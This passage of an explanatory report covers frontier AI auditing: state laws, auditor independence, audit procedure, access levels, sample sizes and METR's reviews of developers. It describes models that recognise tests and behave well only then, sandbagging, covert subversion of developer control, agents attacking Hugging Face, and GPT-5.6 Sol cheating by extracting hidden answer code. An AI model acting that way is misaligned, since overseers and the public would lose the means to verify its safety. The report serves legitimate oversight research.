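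These proposals would turn the IVO model from a voluntary scheme into a licensed profession with guaranteed work, but they need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly, but he named incident reporting and shutdown powers as his priorities, not auditor licensing. Virginia is at an earlier stage, since HB 797, the law behind its study of the IVO model, does not designate anyone.

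### Professional standards

Auditors can also set their own standards. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, covering the evaluator's independence, its access to the model and its openness about its methods. A shared minimum strengthens evaluators' bargaining position, because a developer that offers poor terms cannot as easily find another evaluator who will accept them. But the standard is voluntary, and an evaluator may decide that poor access is better than none, as SecureBio did when OpenAI gave it less time with Astra than agreed.

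Older industries use a more layered system. The international bodies ISO and IEC publish rules for organisations that check others, including ISO/IEC 17065 for product certifiers and ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies. The rules cover impartiality, staff competence, record keeping and complaints. ISO and IEC leave enforcement to national accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, which assess the certifiers and inspectors and must follow a standard of their own.

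Part of this system already extends to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how a company should manage its AI work, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it. But a certificate mainly shows that a company has an orderly process. A developer could assign every risk to a named manager, review its policies every year and still release a dangerous model. Nor does accreditation to issue these certificates prove that an auditor can find out what a frontier model is capable of. The ISO/IEC rules could cover much of what AI auditors need on impartiality and record-keeping, but someone would have to add technical requirements and find assessors who understand them.

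### An oversight body like the PCAOB

Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits the auditors. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB, which writes auditing standards and inspects the firms. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 such companies, and at least every three years otherwise. If it finds serious misconduct, it can fine a firm, bar individuals from the profession or revoke a firm's registration. Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers provide most of its funding. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its rules.

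California's agency can investigate after a complaint, whereas PCAOB inspectors choose audits and read the files whether or not anyone has complained. This matters because the auditor and the client are the people most likely to notice a lenient audit, and both benefit from it.

Inspection seems to improve auditors' work. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their governments did not allow it. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Even with inspections in place, PCAOB staff found in 2023 that auditors had gathered too little evidence for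 their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. The staff pick many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

An AI version would have the advantage that inspectors could review every audit at first, because there will be few audits of large developers. But they would need to rerun a test on the same version of the model to check its result properly, and California's ten-year rule covers the auditor's documents, not the developer's old models. Disciplining auditors would also be difficult. If only four organisations could do a certain kind of audit, barring one would remove a quarter of the supply, and all four would know that the regulator was reluctant to do it.

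### When the developer chooses and pays

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that independent evaluators can have a conflict of interest because they sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. Even an honest auditor faces the same pressure to be lenient that credit-rating agencies faced before 2008. SB 813 and the Illinois Act both forbid fees that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes an auditor's report can still hire a different auditor next time.

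The problem also exists without fees. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). There is no evidence that this changed METR's findings, but a developer that provides the resources for an investigation can control the size of future ones.

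There are reasonable arguments for making the developer pay. This puts the cost on the company that creates the risk, and a developer may know better than a state official which auditor has the right skills. Auditors also have reputations to protect, but that is a weak safeguard because most customers of an AI company cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

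Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them in a new system for two years, while the rest carried on as before. The new system had several parts:

- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, higher than plants usually paid.
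- Technical staff went back to some of the plants and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also sent their own teams to measure pollution so they could check the auditors' reports. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' reported readings fell just below the limit.

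Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the regulator had assigned and paid them. This suggests that incentives, rather than a shortage of honest people, had caused most of the false reports. Average pollution from the plants also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

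For AI, the trial is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can produce worthless reports, and that better incentives can quickly fix much of the problem. It is weaker evidence for any single reform, because the researchers introduced several at once. Assigning auditors at random might have achieved much less without the repeat measurements.

Emissions are also easier to check than most of what an AI auditor examines, because the law set a numerical limit and a second team could measure the same chimney. A second team could similarly check some parts of an AI audit, such as whether staff ran a test on the date they claimed or whether customers use the version that the testers saw. But if an auditor concludes that a developer's safeguards are "adequate", a second auditor may disagree without either being dishonest. I expect Gujarat's reforms would work best on the factual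 parts of an audit and much less well on such judgments.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to share out among them, whereas there are only a few frontier developers and perhaps two or three organisations that can test a model for a particular biological risk. Finally, the plants had reason to care about an honest report because the regulator could already impose heavy penalties, including closure, but an audit of an AI developer may not carry the same threat.

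### Four ways to protect independence

*Random assignment* prevents auditors from winning their next contract by writing a lenient report. It also prevents officials from favouring an auditor they like, as they could if California let them choose. A purely random draw might send a cybersecurity firm to assess biological risks, so the draw would have to be among auditors qualified for the task. The developer would also need a way to object to an auditor with ties to a competitor.

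With *pooled fees*, developers pay into a common fund, which pays the auditors. A developer can then no longer bargain over the price or delay payment after a critical report. But if it still chooses its auditor, most of the pressure on the auditor remains. Somebody also has to set the fees, and if they are too low, auditors will do less thorough work.

*Cooling-off periods* address the conflict of interest that arises when individual auditors hope to work for the client. In American financial auditing, a firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. Such a rule is easy to adopt, but it doesn't reduce the firm's dependence on the client's fees.

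*Limits on fee dependence* address an audit firm's reliance on income from a single client. Suppose a $1 million engagement with a developer would make up 20% of an audit firm's $5 million annual income. The international code of ethics for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed company supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. Britain's standard generally bars a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly supplies more than 10%. To accept the $1 million and stay within these limits, the firm would need an annual income of about $6.7 million under the international code and $10 million under the British standard.

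A specialist firm would find it very hard to keep each client's share of its income low. If all its clients paid equal fees, it would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10%. Only six companies signed the White House Accord. A strict limit would therefore favour large accounting firms, which have plenty of other income, over the small organisations that know the most about frontier models. Nonprofits could rely on donations instead, but donors can have interests of their own. Free credits further complicate the calculation. For an organisation with an income of $5 million, $400,000 in credits would equal 8% of income, even if no fee was paid.

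SB 813 sets no percentage, but the agency could include one in the criteria due in May 2027. A limit that started at, say, 25% and tightened as the market grew would harm specialists less. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from pooled fees would do more for independence than any percentage, because an auditor could then rely heavily on frontier work without needing any one developer's goodwill.

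### One designation or fifty?

Technology trade associations opposed SB 813. The industry's general complaint about state AI laws is that companies need a single national standard, and this applies to auditors as well. If every state designated its own auditors, a developer might have to pay several of them to examine the same safeguards.

Supporters can point out that SB 813 requires the agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept reports that a company has commissioned for similar purposes, if they meet California's requirements. Mondaq cautions that acceptance is not automatic, because someone would have to compare the requirements and fill any gaps.

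Large developers could absorb the cost of some overlap, but small auditors might not be able to. A nonprofit with ten employees could spend months applying in different states, and there are already too few auditors. A single federal licence would avoid this, and the FRONTIER Act would create one for the most demanding assessments. States could also avoid it by agreeing to recognise one another's designations, but auditors might then apply wherever the test was easiest unless the states had first agreed on a minimum standard.

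## How is an audit carried out, from scope to report?

Frontier AI auditing has no standard procedure yet, but Brundage and colleagues propose one that borrows from older kinds of audit. The auditor and the developer sign a contract and agree on the scope. The auditor then obtains access, gathers and analyses evidence, and writes a report. Afterwards, someone monitors for changes that would make the report out of date. In this section's example, the client is the imaginary developer that said its model "cannot give serious help with a cyberattack".

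OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

### Agreeing the terms

An auditor needs a contract that stops the developer from steering the result. It will ask to choose its own methods, publish its conclusions whatever they are, and tell readers what it could not see. It also needs time, technical help and enough compute to run its tests. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. The developer will want the auditor to keep its secrets and accept liability for leaks.

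The contract should also protect the auditor's tests. If the developer trains its next model on the questions, that model may score well for that reason alone. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also hide distinctive marker text, called canary data, among the questions. If a later model can reproduce the marker, its training data probably included the test.

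A lack of time often weakens audits. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the three outside researchers who investigated initially got two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The November agreements allow more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site.

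But OpenAI agreed different terms with each organisation, and Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve individual team members. A developer with that power could keep out the person most likely to find a fault, though it may also have ordinary security reasons for vetting people. Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish its findings.

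### Deciding what to examine

The developer in the example might propose that the auditor look only at the public version of the new model. An accurate report on that version could still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The auditor may never see a developer's riskier models. A developer usually has many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, the public model might refuse to write attack code while the developer runs a version without refusals on an internal server.

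A developer can also change a model's settings after the test. The model's behaviour depends partly on its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the filters around it and the tools it can use. If the developer left the weights untouched but let the model run code on the internet, the auditor's result would no longer apply.

Testing parts separately can miss dangers that arise when they are combined. A user could ask for a harmless-looking network scanner in one chat and a password-testing script in another, then use them together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out piece by piece when it works for hours as an agent with several tools. Testing a model alone can also overstate risk, because a model with worrying skills may pose little risk when strong controls are in place.

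Finally, a company with a well-protected public service may still secure its model weights poorly. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters and account checks that the auditor found effective.

Another problem is that outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

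A narrow scope still has advantages, because a small team cannot examine a whole company in six weeks and a precise question is easier to answer. METR will begin with OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

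In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi considers it a larger gap that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Whether a developer does so is the main question Illinois will require auditors to answer from 2028.

The contract should let the auditor widen the agreed scope during the audit. For example, if a log shows that staff have been using an undisclosed model for hacking research, the auditor should be able to investigate.

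### Setting the criteria

The auditor has to define "serious help" precisely before testing starts. For example, the model might fail if it enables people with little hacking experience to complete any of 20 realistic attacks that they could not complete with a search engine. Writing down such a rule in advance, which scientists call pre-registration, stops either side from changing it after seeing the scores.

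Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI, so two careful auditors may still disagree about what passes.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to build the audit around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert efforts to undermine its developer's control:

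- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims depend on one another. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be much less reassuring.

### How much of the model the auditor can see

Auditors distinguish several kinds of access:

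- With *black-box* access, the auditor sends requests to the model and reads the answers.
- *Gray-box* access adds a partial view of how the model reached its answer, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gave to possible next words.
- *White-box* access covers the whole model, including its weights and internal calculations.
- *Outside-the-box* access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, logs and internal test results.

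For the cyberattack claim, black-box tests of the public version would show how well its refusals hold. To test the underlying skill, the auditor needs a version without refusals, or permission to remove them through further training (fine-tuning). White-box access would also let the auditor look for internal signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

People have disagreed about how much access auditors need since at least 2024. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they need at least black-box access, because black-box tests provide direct evidence about the system and still work after the developer changes the model's design. The paper also says that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim looks weaker since Transluce's August 2026 experiment, in which answers varied with who the user appeared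 to be.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues criticise wider auditing practice, pointing out that many of the best techniques need access to a model's weights or internal calculations, or the ability to fine-tune it. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results. The two papers are compatible, because a minimum level of access need not be enough for a rigorous audit.

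More recent proposals combine access to the model with access to information about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs black-box access with minimal information, gray-box with substantial information and white-box with comprehensive information. It relates these three levels to the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice. This would give European evaluators specific levels of access to request, although according to the paper the levels will likely need adjustment as practice changes.

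### Keeping the developer's secrets safe

Developers have good reason to worry about giving auditors white-box access, since a copy of the weights would be very valuable to a rival or a foreign government. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called *de facto white-box* access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model, but only indirectly, and cannot copy the weights.

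The simplest way to protect a developer's secrets is to have the auditor work in a secure room at the developer's offices, on a monitored computer that cannot send files out. Companies negotiating a merger use a similar arrangement, in which a separate "clean team" reads the confidential papers and stays out of decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest. A developer can also divide its secrets among several auditors so that no one person sees everything. The auditor's tests need protection too, because a developer that can watch them can prepare its next model for them.

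A technical alternative is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides the data inside it even from the machine's owner. The developer puts in its model, the auditor puts in its tests, and only the agreed results come out. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues say the technique needs to become much more efficient before it can handle frontier models.

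### Documents, staff and computing power

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to check a developer's own safety work. In *replication*, the auditor reruns the developer's tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold. This can expose errors in how staff ran or scored the tests. In a *methodology review*, the auditor examines whether the tests measure the right thing. A set of hacking puzzles, for instance, may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real company. In a *holistic review*, the auditor follows the argument from the test results to the decision to release the model, looking for weak steps and unstated assumptions.

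Replication can reproduce a test's design flaws without exposing them, and a review on paper won't reveal mistakes made in running the test.

Interviews help the auditor learn what the documents leave out, for example that a team skipped a test because the launch was two days away. What the auditor learns depends on which employees are allowed to talk. Under the November terms, if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

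OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. The point about standards is fair, but an employee with bad news may not want the company to know that they spoke to an assessor. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, which would help.

An auditor can look for models the developer has not mentioned by using *compute accounting*, which compares the computing power the developer had with the work its records show. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and its logs account for 8.6 million. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing 400,000 chip-days amount to about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly a seventh of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, so the gap is too small for a whole training run of that size,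 but easily large enough for the fine-tuning needed to strip the refusals from an existing model. The method is also technically difficult, and auditors who work at lower levels of assurance will mostly have to trust the company's figures.

The auditor must also confirm that customers use the model it tested. Brundage and colleagues report that companies sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluators. To detect a change, the auditor can send the same requests many times to the tested model and the one customers use, then compare how often each answer appears. A clear difference means something has changed, perhaps the weights or only a setting. Researchers know less about how to detect a changed system prompt or filter. A stronger method is to have the developer record a tamper-evident digital fingerprint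 of the system, which the auditor can check later.

All this can produce more material than people can read. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An auditor who relies on AI agents should at least have people recheck a random sample of their work.

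### How many test runs are enough?

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time. An auditor therefore has to repeat each test and decide how many times to run it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 6.3% of runs, so each run has a 93.7% chance of looking clean. If the runs are independent, an auditor who does ten has about a 52% chance (0.937^10) of missing the problem. With fifty runs, that chance falls to about 4%.

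The auditor doesn't know the true failure rate and has to infer it from the results. Suppose it sees no failures in 300 runs. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. When no run fails, dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately this bound.

With a 1% bound on its failure rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 runs without a failure.

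The calculation also rests on assumptions that often fail. One is that the runs are independent. If the auditor ran ten tasks 30 times each, and failure depends entirely on the task, it has tested only ten cases. The upper bound on the share of tasks that cause failures is then about 26%, not 1%. Another is that whoever scores the runs notices every failure. If they miss half, the 1% bound doubles to about 2%.

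The hardest assumption to defend is that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Suppose the model that misbehaves 6.3% of the time recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Its failure rate in testing drops to 0.63%, so 50 runs would now miss the problem about 73% of the time, and 300 runs about 15% of the time. If the model recognised every test, even a million clean runs would not show how it behaves in real use.

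Repeating the test won't fix this, so the auditor needs different evidence, such as records of real use, tests that closely imitate ordinary requests, or signs in the model's internals that it has detected the test.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

After analysing the evidence, the auditor has to say how sure it is of its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), ranging from the lowest, where the auditor largely trusts the company on what it cannot check, to the highest, where it assumes that the company may be trying to deceive it. The dates and costs in the table are estimates that Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

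| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated readiness | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, plus their written reasoning; filters switched off on request; some internal documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Skills that only expert prompting brings out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | Already achievable | $300,000 to $600,000 |
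| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of training logs; compute records; interviews in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware supplies | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment | Several million dollars a year |
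| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Cost should be a smaller obstacle than the shortage of qualified people and developers' reluctance to share secrets. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just met the $500 million threshold in Illinois.

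The estimate for AAL-1 was sound because early examples already existed. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first of these.

AAL-2 seems to be behind schedule. The November pilots have some of its features, such as Apollo's four-month stay and access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. But AAL-2 also requires interviews across the safety, security, policy and product teams, and a check on how the company makes decisions in practice. Under their published terms, none of the four assessments does all of this. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of follow-up work in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.

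AAL-3 by early 2027 now looks unlikely, at least at OpenAI. It would require continuous access to internal communications about safety, and the current assessors cannot read Slack. The company would have to agree to that access, so technical progress alone would not be enough.

The paper that proposes these levels describes them as preliminary. They are based on judgment about what each kind of audit should catch, not on measured detection rates. An oversight body could eventually test them by planting known faults and counting how many the auditors find.

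### From draft to final report

The auditor first shows the developer a draft of the report. The developer can correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditor missed, but it should not be able to negotiate the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to log the developer's comments and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers can see what the developer objected to and how the auditor responded.

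The final report should state:

- which risks, models and parts of the company the auditor examined, and what it left out and why
- the level of assurance
- the conclusion, with any reservations
- the reasoning behind the conclusion
- recommended repairs
- as much of the method and evidence as the auditor can safely disclose

For the cyberattack claim, the auditor could report that in three weeks of testing, with refusals switched off, the model did not enable novices to complete any of the 20 attacks, and that the audit did not cover the company's internal models or the security of its weights. This conclusion is less reassuring than "the model is safe", but it is better because a hospital or a ministry could use it to decide what else it needs to ask.

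The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators should receive the full report. The public might get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Without that statement, a company could publish only the favourable findings from a mixed report.

The November agreements restrict what evidence the auditors can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi, which may limit what the public learns about some of the models it knows least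 about.

### When a conclusion expires

An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers often change their systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to list the conditions its conclusion depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the conclusion should lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance until the auditor reviews the change.

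In the example, the auditor might state in the report that its conclusion holds only while the model cannot run code on outside networks. If the developer added that ability in April, customers could no longer rely on a report from March. The developer should warn the auditor before making such a change, and automatic monitoring should detect the change if the developer gives no warning. It is difficult to decide which changes matter. A slightly looser filter might matter, while a new colour scheme would not, and the field has not agreed on a threshold.

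Some audit findings also go out of date faster than others. A company's management and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident should prompt its own review. Filters and settings can change overnight and need continuous automatic checks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment of embedded work, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The Illinois Act requires an audit only once a year, so for much of that year the latest report may describe a model the developer has since changed or replaced.

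## What have outside assessments of frontier developers found?

As of early December 2026, no outside organisation appears to have published a full audit of a frontier AI developer. The existing assessments are narrower, and most come from METR. It has reviewed companies' own risk reports, tested individual models, helped to investigate one serious incident and sent a researcher into OpenAI for three weeks. METR has usually agreed with developers that the catastrophic risk from their current models was low, but it has often found their evidence for this weak. In some cases the developer corrected a mistake or fixed a fault as a result.

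METR accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Government institutes also test models, but they do not audit the companies. Any blind spots METR has will therefore affect much of what the public knows.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. The first, in 2025, was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a weakness in Anthropic's code that a future model could exploit. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

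For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and a critique by another Anthropic team, and gave the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the reasoning the model writes before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, so their absence from its reasoning would be weak evidence that it has none. Anthropic first answered that training had penalised the model in this way only to a negligible extent. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the extent might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A tester with access only to the model would probably have missed this problem.

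An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the others. METR still thought the model might recognise a test without showing this in its reasoning, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. But it agreed that the risk was low, because the model's abilities were limited.

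METR could check only some of what Anthropic told it. It wanted to look for contradictions by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how far the company had scaled up training between models.

Anthropic wrote a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with the conclusion but raised two major objections. Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, and Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own was a small survey of employees. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

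METR added that its confidence was based partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but it exists only after a release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

Anthropic also told METR privately about problems that its report did not mention. An automated scan for bad incentives in the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though staff had done a basic check of those by hand. One experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological flaws and had probably overstated that ability. Correcting this made the model look slightly less dangerous, but METR also became slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

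The next review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had again relied on a small staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation supported it. A regulator who read only METR's conclusion would have missed that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. An auditor should therefore give one opinion on whether a claim is true and another on whether the developer's evidence supports it.

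METR published two reviews of different parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. Its reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The disagreement matters because companies use such thresholds to decide when to take further precautions.

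Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### How fast is Anthropic's own research speeding up?

The November review was part of a larger project to measure how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR interviewed researchers and received benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of how models were progressing. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

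METR's estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems). At the low end, a year's progress at the old pace would take about nine months. At the high end, it would take about four months, and a yearly audit could miss what used to be three years of progress.

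Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep them from the public, but it would not prevent a second auditor from examining the same material under the same duty of confidentiality.

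### A result that depends on the scoring rule

METR often summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*. It gives the model software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds in half its attempts.

In June 2026 METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

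| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in all three cases. METR set the model more than 100 tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and the longest ones have a large effect on the estimate. When METR left out attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of these tasks.

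No rule for scoring cheating is obviously right. Counting it as success overstates the model's skill, because finding the answer to a week-long task does not show that the model can do a week's work. Counting it as failure may understate that skill, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. The amount of cheating may be more informative than any of the time horizons for someone who wants to know whether the model will respect limits.

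Suppose a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 48 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard scoring rule but covered under either of the other two. Anyone writing such a threshold would also have to specify the scoring rule before the results are known. The auditor should also report how often the model cheated and what instructions it received, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate of cheating.

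METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Because its own measurement failed, METR had to rely partly on figures from the company it was testing. This could become more common, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

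### The Hugging Face incident

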